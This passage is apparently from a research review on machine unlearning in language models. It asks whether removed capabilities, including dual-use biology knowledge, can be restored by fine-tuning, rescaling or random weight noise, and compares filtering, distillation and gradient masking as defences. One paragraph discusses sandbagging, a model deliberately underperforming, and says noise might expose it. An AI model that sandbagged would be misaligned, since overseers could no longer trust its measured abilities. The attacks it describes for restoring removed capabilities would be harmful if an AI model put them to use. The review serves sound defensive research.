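where R is the distance from the starting point to the bottom of the bowl, and rᵢ is how far the low-loss region extends in direction i. Sharply curved directions have a small rᵢ. Take 1,000 weights, with rᵢ = 10 in 900 directions and 0.1 in the other 100. From a distance of 1, about 108 random directions are enough. From a distance of 10 it takes up to about 550, and from 30 up to about 910.

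The experiments showed the same pattern. When Larsen and colleagues trained small image classifiers normally for a few steps and then restricted them to random directions, the classifiers needed fewer directions to reach high accuracy. By the same reasoning, an unlearned model that stays close to the original should need fewer random directions to restore the function than a network that starts far from any solution. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that distance from the original predicts resistance to relearning. A direct test would compare how many random directions an unlearned model and its retrained baseline need, but neither Li and colleagues nor Larsen and colleagues studied unlearning.

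Well-chosen directions are far more useful than random ones. Larsen and colleagues also trained again from the start using only the main directions in which the weights had moved during a complete training run. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy. For an unlearned model, the single direction back to the original weights would be enough, but finding it requires those weights.

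### Concepts that return after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked directly for regrowth. They fine-tuned small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations in text, and ranked the neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the original task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of the model's answers that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

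| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered quickly, but retraining taught it the task again, and it had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally. Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a similarly pruned model that had never learned the task, so the speed of recovery is not evidence that anything survived the pruning. The DistilGPT2 results are even weaker, because removing random neurons did more damage than removing those ranked as crucial. This suggests that the ranking missed much of what the model relied on.

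Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, while layer 4's had risen from 14% to 20%. One neuron in layer 5 had originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, the words it responded to most included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", along with some of the old ones. The neurons that took over the concept tended to have represented similar ideas before, although Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose.

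In Xu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, relearning moved the activations back towards their original pattern. Together, the two studies suggest that training reuses the original mechanism if it is still there and can build a replacement elsewhere if it is not. Keeping pruned weights at zero therefore does not guarantee that the capability stays removed.

### Compensation without retraining

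A network sometimes seems to repair itself without training when researchers ablate a component, which means replacing its output while the model runs, for example with zeros. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model with seven billion weights. In one example, removing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the model's prediction, which made up for part of the loss. Most other attention layers hardly changed. The result was surprising because the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages a network to develop backups by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

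*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were removed. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. One cause is the final normalisation layer, which rescales the remaining signal. Another is a small set of neurons that normally erase part of a head's contribution and erase less when the head is gone.

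Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is mostly of this last kind. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. One or two neurons in each model, the core, carried just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the core's signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution closely followed a straight line,

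E(λ) = own + γλ.

In 52 of these, γ was negative, which makes the component a counterweight to the core. Suppose a core adds 10 to a model's preference for the right answer, and a counterweight with γ = −2 subtracts 2. Removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the preference falls by 8 instead of 10. The drop is smaller because the counterweight no longer subtracts anything, although it looks as if another component has replaced part of the core's contribution.

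The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on once the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at three strengths, and it predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. But they chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

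Other work suggests that real backups also exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that look irrelevant in an intact model and become important only after the main ones are removed. It ranks components by how much their importance grows when others are missing. This method correctly identifies the known backup heads in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, and the paper also tests it on eight other models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in a Pythia model with 410 million weights. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

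All of this compensation happens while the model processes a single prompt, so a benchmark score measured after pruning already includes it. If the model fails the benchmark, no further layer will take over on its own. A developer who prunes according to importance in the intact model can still miss dormant backups. A partly working backup could also speed up relearning, but ablation experiments cannot establish this because they do not change the weights.

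### Task experts close to pretrained weights

The strongest recent support for abundant solutions nearby comes from Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to every weight of a pretrained language model and counted how often it improved the model's score on a task. Their "solution density" is the probability

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where s is the score and m is the required improvement. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 per weight, the density rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, whose models range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved copies were specialists, so noise that helped with mathematics might harm chemistry. Gan and Isola call such a neighbourhood a thicket.

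RandOpt, a training method based on this finding, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods. The best single copy did considerably worse than the vote, and the method failed on a small GPT-2 model and on models without pretraining.

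A "task expert" here is any copy that scores better on a benchmark, whether or not it has gained a new ability. Gan and Isola examined the gains of a three-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and RandOpt fixed the format. On another 12.3%, RandOpt corrected a wrong answer. Gan and Isola leave open whether random guessing could produce dramatically new skills.

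Gan and Isola also considered whether the noise was undoing "sandbagging", where training has taught a model to perform below its real ability. A 2025 paper by Tice and colleagues had argued that noise can expose sandbagging. They reject this explanation for their own results, partly because RandOpt also improved OLMo, whose public training data and methods include nothing that teaches sandbagging. The possibility still matters for unlearning, because a suppressed capability is much like a sandbagged one.

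### The same gains with frozen weights

In October 2026, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, by Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, reproduced the gains and showed that they do not depend on changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then turns the scores into probabilities. Dufour and colleagues kept the weights fixed and added a random number to each token's logit, using the same numbers for every question and every step of the answer. They then selected the best versions and combined their answers by voting, as RandOpt does. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The ordinary voting column uses repeated random samples from the unchanged model, with no selection.

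| Task | Original model | Noise on all weights | Ordinary voting | Noise on logits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 36.3% | 42.7% |

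The weight-noise method chose from 5,000 copies and the logit method from only 1,000. With 1,000 copies each, weight noise reached 74.7% on MATH-500 and logit noise reached 81.3%. With 5,000 each, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each scored higher in three of the other six.

Adding noise to one part of the model was nearly as effective as adding it everywhere. On Countdown, changing any single component of the first transformer block recovered at least 85% of the gain. Dufour and colleagues explain this with the approximation

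logits(θ + noise) ≈ logits(θ) + J × noise,

where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Small noise anywhere in the network acts mainly by shifting the logits. In their test on Countdown, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's preferred next token.

The same pattern held for images. Dufour and colleagues added noise to a vision model with 6.7 billion weights and retrained only a simple classifier on top of it. On two datasets where the test images differed from the training images, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by at most one point. When they added noise to the classifier's logits instead, it rose by 6.2 and 5.0 points.

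This is a convincing alternative explanation of the benchmark gains, but it does not disprove that nearby experts exist. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that their language experiments stop at seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found that the density of these experts was still rising in larger models.

### What the dispute changes for removal

If dense thickets of real experts also surround unlearned models, unlearning has to remove the capability from a whole neighbourhood of weight settings, not only the released one. Otherwise, someone might find a capable copy by testing random changes, without computing a gradient. If Dufour and colleagues' explanation is right, the gains depend on answers the frozen model can already produce some of the time. A fixed shift in the logits is the same for every question, so it cannot supply a missing fact, but it could bring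 back an answer that unlearning had pushed just below the model's first choice. Random changes might then restore a capability that unlearning had only suppressed at the output, but not one it had removed.

Simple geometry also suggests that noise would rarely reverse unlearning by moving the weights back to where they were. Noise of 0.001 per weight moves a model with seven billion weights a total distance of about 84, but typically only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance. If unlearning had moved the weights a distance of 1, the closest of 5,000 noisy copies would usually go less than half a percent of the way back to the original. Noise that restored the capability would have to reach a different solution or disrupt whatever was blocking the old one.

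Neither paper tests an unlearned model, and their benchmarks mostly measure skills that the original model already has to some degree. A test on unlearned models would also need careful scoring, because a bias towards one option could raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without restoring any knowledge. On the chemistry task, for example, logit noise improved accuracy largely by making the model choose the most common answer more often. Accuracy averaged equally over the possible answers was only 26.7% with logit noise, compared with 29.7% with weight noise. The retrained baseline would be a useful control, because if the same noise raised its score just as much, the improvement would not be evidence that the removed capability had survived.

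## Is a model that never learned the behaviour harder to retrain?

If solutions were so abundant that any capability was easy to add, a model that had never learned one would acquire it about as quickly as an unlearned model regains it. A large difference in speed would suggest that what the unlearned model has kept matters more than the abundance of solutions. The evidence so far is mixed. The model that had never learned the material learned it more slowly than the unlearned models on TOFU, but faster in the BERT-Tiny test. Neither case is much like removing a whole field of knowledge from a large language model. Testing that requires a model pretrained without the field.

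### Pretraining without dual-use biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they filtered out text on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help with either medicine or weapons.

The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let about half of them through. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. On one labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the dual-use documents, but only 44%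 of the documents it flagged were dual-use.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and the weakly filtered one 44.7%. On WMDP's biology questions, the strong filter lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Flaws in the test probably explain much of that gap. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right option on 32% of the questions without seeing the question. With those questions removed, the scores were 43.2% without filtering and 34.7% with the strong filter. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

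O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of papers about dual-use biology. After 10,000 steps the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered model, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid Circuit Breakers, left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That is too strong, since the model's scores did rise with training. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), is more careful and concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. It suggests that good training data may be the scarcer resource, since WMDP and its datasets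 cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning looks smaller when the retraining uses the benchmark's own questions instead of scientific papers. In Rosati and colleagues' tests for SpecDef, the strongly filtered model took an average of 126 steps to reach 60% at the highest learning rate, compared with 20 to 66 for the nine defended versions of Llama. The filtered model was slower even though it started from a higher score than any of them. But it was a different and weaker base model, and an undefended Llama needed only 10 steps, so some of the gap may not be due to filtering.

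### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

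Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. For example, models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate capabilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems.

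### A fresh network with the same outputs

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to pay for pretraining again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to get a similar result. Their first experiment is also the most direct test of why unlearned models relearn quickly.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set. In a second setting, the model had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. For each setting, they also produced a retrained baseline and trained two students to imitate its outputs, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the baseline almost perfectly on the retain and forget sets.

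When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on the forget set, the student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the baseline. The student that started from random weights relearned at close to the baseline's speed. These results held at every learning rate they tried.

The difference must come from the weights, because the three models had nearly the same outputs and the same architecture, and therefore the same number of available solutions. The simplest explanation is that the first student still had much of the machinery for Korean or multiplication. This is strong evidence that an abundance of solutions isn't enough to make relearning easy, though the models were small. Weights that compute the same function can also train at different speeds, so some of the difference could come from how the original weights were scaled.

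A developer who wants to avoid full retraining has no baseline to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher and trained a fresh student on its outputs. They tried this with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability on forget-set text. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, some nearly as slowly as the baseline. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

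Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ = (1 − α) θᵤ + αβN,

where θᵤ is the unlearned model, N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or has used up the training data. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as the retrained baseline for 60–80% of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

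The amount of noise mattered much less than α. Shrinking the old weights alone can also work, which suggests the benefit comes from damaging the whole network and then repairing only the behaviour worth keeping. Weight Distortion, the method that worked well on image classifiers, follows the same logic.

The results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. But it also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.9 points, and other methods offered a similar balance of durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the student had too little training, since they repaired it with only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. That is plausible, but the evidence for UNDO still comes mainly from small models and artificial tasks.

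### The rescaling test

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results. They rescaled the strongly filtered and unfiltered models in the same output-preserving way that had sped up BERT-Tiny. They then trained each version on most of WMDP's biology questions and held out 100 for testing. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
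|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% | 125 |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also reversed the ranking when used to slow the unfiltered model, which then learned more slowly than the original filtered model. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues describe the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* as "simply artifacts of the parameterization". They add that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once researchers account for rescaling. Later they limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, and accept that filtering can still slow relearning.

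The narrower conclusion is well supported, but the stronger one is not. By the logic of the paper's theorem, a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning form of both models. The paper instead compares a sped-up filtered model with an unaltered unfiltered one. Rescaling might speed up the unfiltered model too, and the gap could then return. Slowing the unfiltered model is a useful warning that slow retraining doesn't prove a model never learned the behaviour, but an adversary would have no reason to leave the model slow.

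The two models also differed little before any rescaling, with the filtered model needing 150 steps and the unfiltered one 125. The main result of *Deep Ignorance* came from 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, and a run of about 300 steps on exam questions can't show whether rescaling would close the gap found there.

Accuracy on the training questions may partly reflect memorisation, so the held-out questions better measure what the model has learned. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on them, but with only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone. The test is therefore too small to show whether a gap remains.

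Training on the benchmark can also teach a model its shortcuts. After training, the filtered model in its original form scored 45.3% on the held-out questions, about the same as always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions from MMLU raised WMDP scores by only about two points, but MMLU questions couldn't teach quirks specific to WMDP. Repeating the rescaling test without the guessable questions would help separate knowledge from shortcuts.

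Even so, the result should lower confidence in filtering. The rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, about the same as the 52.8% the unfiltered model scored on the full benchmark before any extra training. If the gain is mostly real knowledge, a few hundred training steps made up for what filtering had removed, at least as measured by this benchmark.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, has also become more pessimistic, for reasons unrelated to rescaling. In a fall post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because people can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. In 2025, O'Brien had thought this mattered less, since someone who already had the relevant data or a search tool would gain little from a chatbot, but has since changed position because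 of how useful AI agents are.

### Storing a capability where it can be cut out

Filters inevitably miss some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the damage by controlling where a model stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some neurons and attention heads for the material that the developer will later remove. It treats the training text in three ways:

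- Text that clearly belongs to the forget set changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that clearly belongs to the retain set, the reserved weights are zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text that is hard to classify can change all the weights.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method can cope with documents that the labelling missed because the reserved weights already specialise in the unwanted subject. An unlabelled article on that subject therefore mostly changes those weights, and zeroing them removes what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and found that unlabelled Spanish stories did mainly update the reserved weights. Leakage into the rest of the network also fell as model size grew from 8 to 64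 million weights, though these models are all far smaller than current language models.

They then used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology text before its loss on biology returned to an ordinary model's level. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million, the same as SGTM. SGTM kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects at the same loss on biology, but it needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

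The SGTM model was trained on biology text, yet it was as hard to retrain as a model trained on almost none. How easily a model relearns a capability seems to depend on whether useful mechanisms remain in its weights, rather than on whether it was ever trained on the material.

Moving knowledge into a removable part is harder once a model has already learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the removable part was deleted, because masking keeps new material out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already stored there. Two further mechanisms moved more of the knowledge, but the method still needed a final clean-up to remove what remained after the deletion.

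### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

The retrained baseline may not be the most resistant model possible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology documents to the training data, but this didn't work. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had better results in *DETER* with suppression during pretraining. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and, at regular intervals during pretraining, took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents.

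The table shows how much biomedical text from the PubMed database, in millions of tokens, each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Each model was trained with the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest for it. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents.

| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
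|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required training by about 20, and its advantage over filtering grew with scale. General loss was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, but the suppressed model did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with filtering alone.

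Filtering alone failed after only 100,000 tokens of retraining, compared with 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Predicting PubMed text presumably depends partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly without learning much medicine. Medical questions are therefore a more informative test of resistance to retraining. On those questions, the suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered ones throughout the longest retraining runs, but by the end they were no worse than the models with token filtering.

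Suppression that began later in pretraining made retraining even harder, but in the larger models it also harmed general ability more. As in the Pythia experiment, the last phase of training influenced relearning the most.

Gradient ascent may have removed knowledge that filtering missed, or it may have left the weights in a form that learns medicine slowly. Choosing the best learning rate for each model rules out only the simplest version of the second explanation, because rescaling can change how fast some weights learn relative to others. A better test would compare the filtered and suppressed models, each in the equivalent form that learns medicine fastest.
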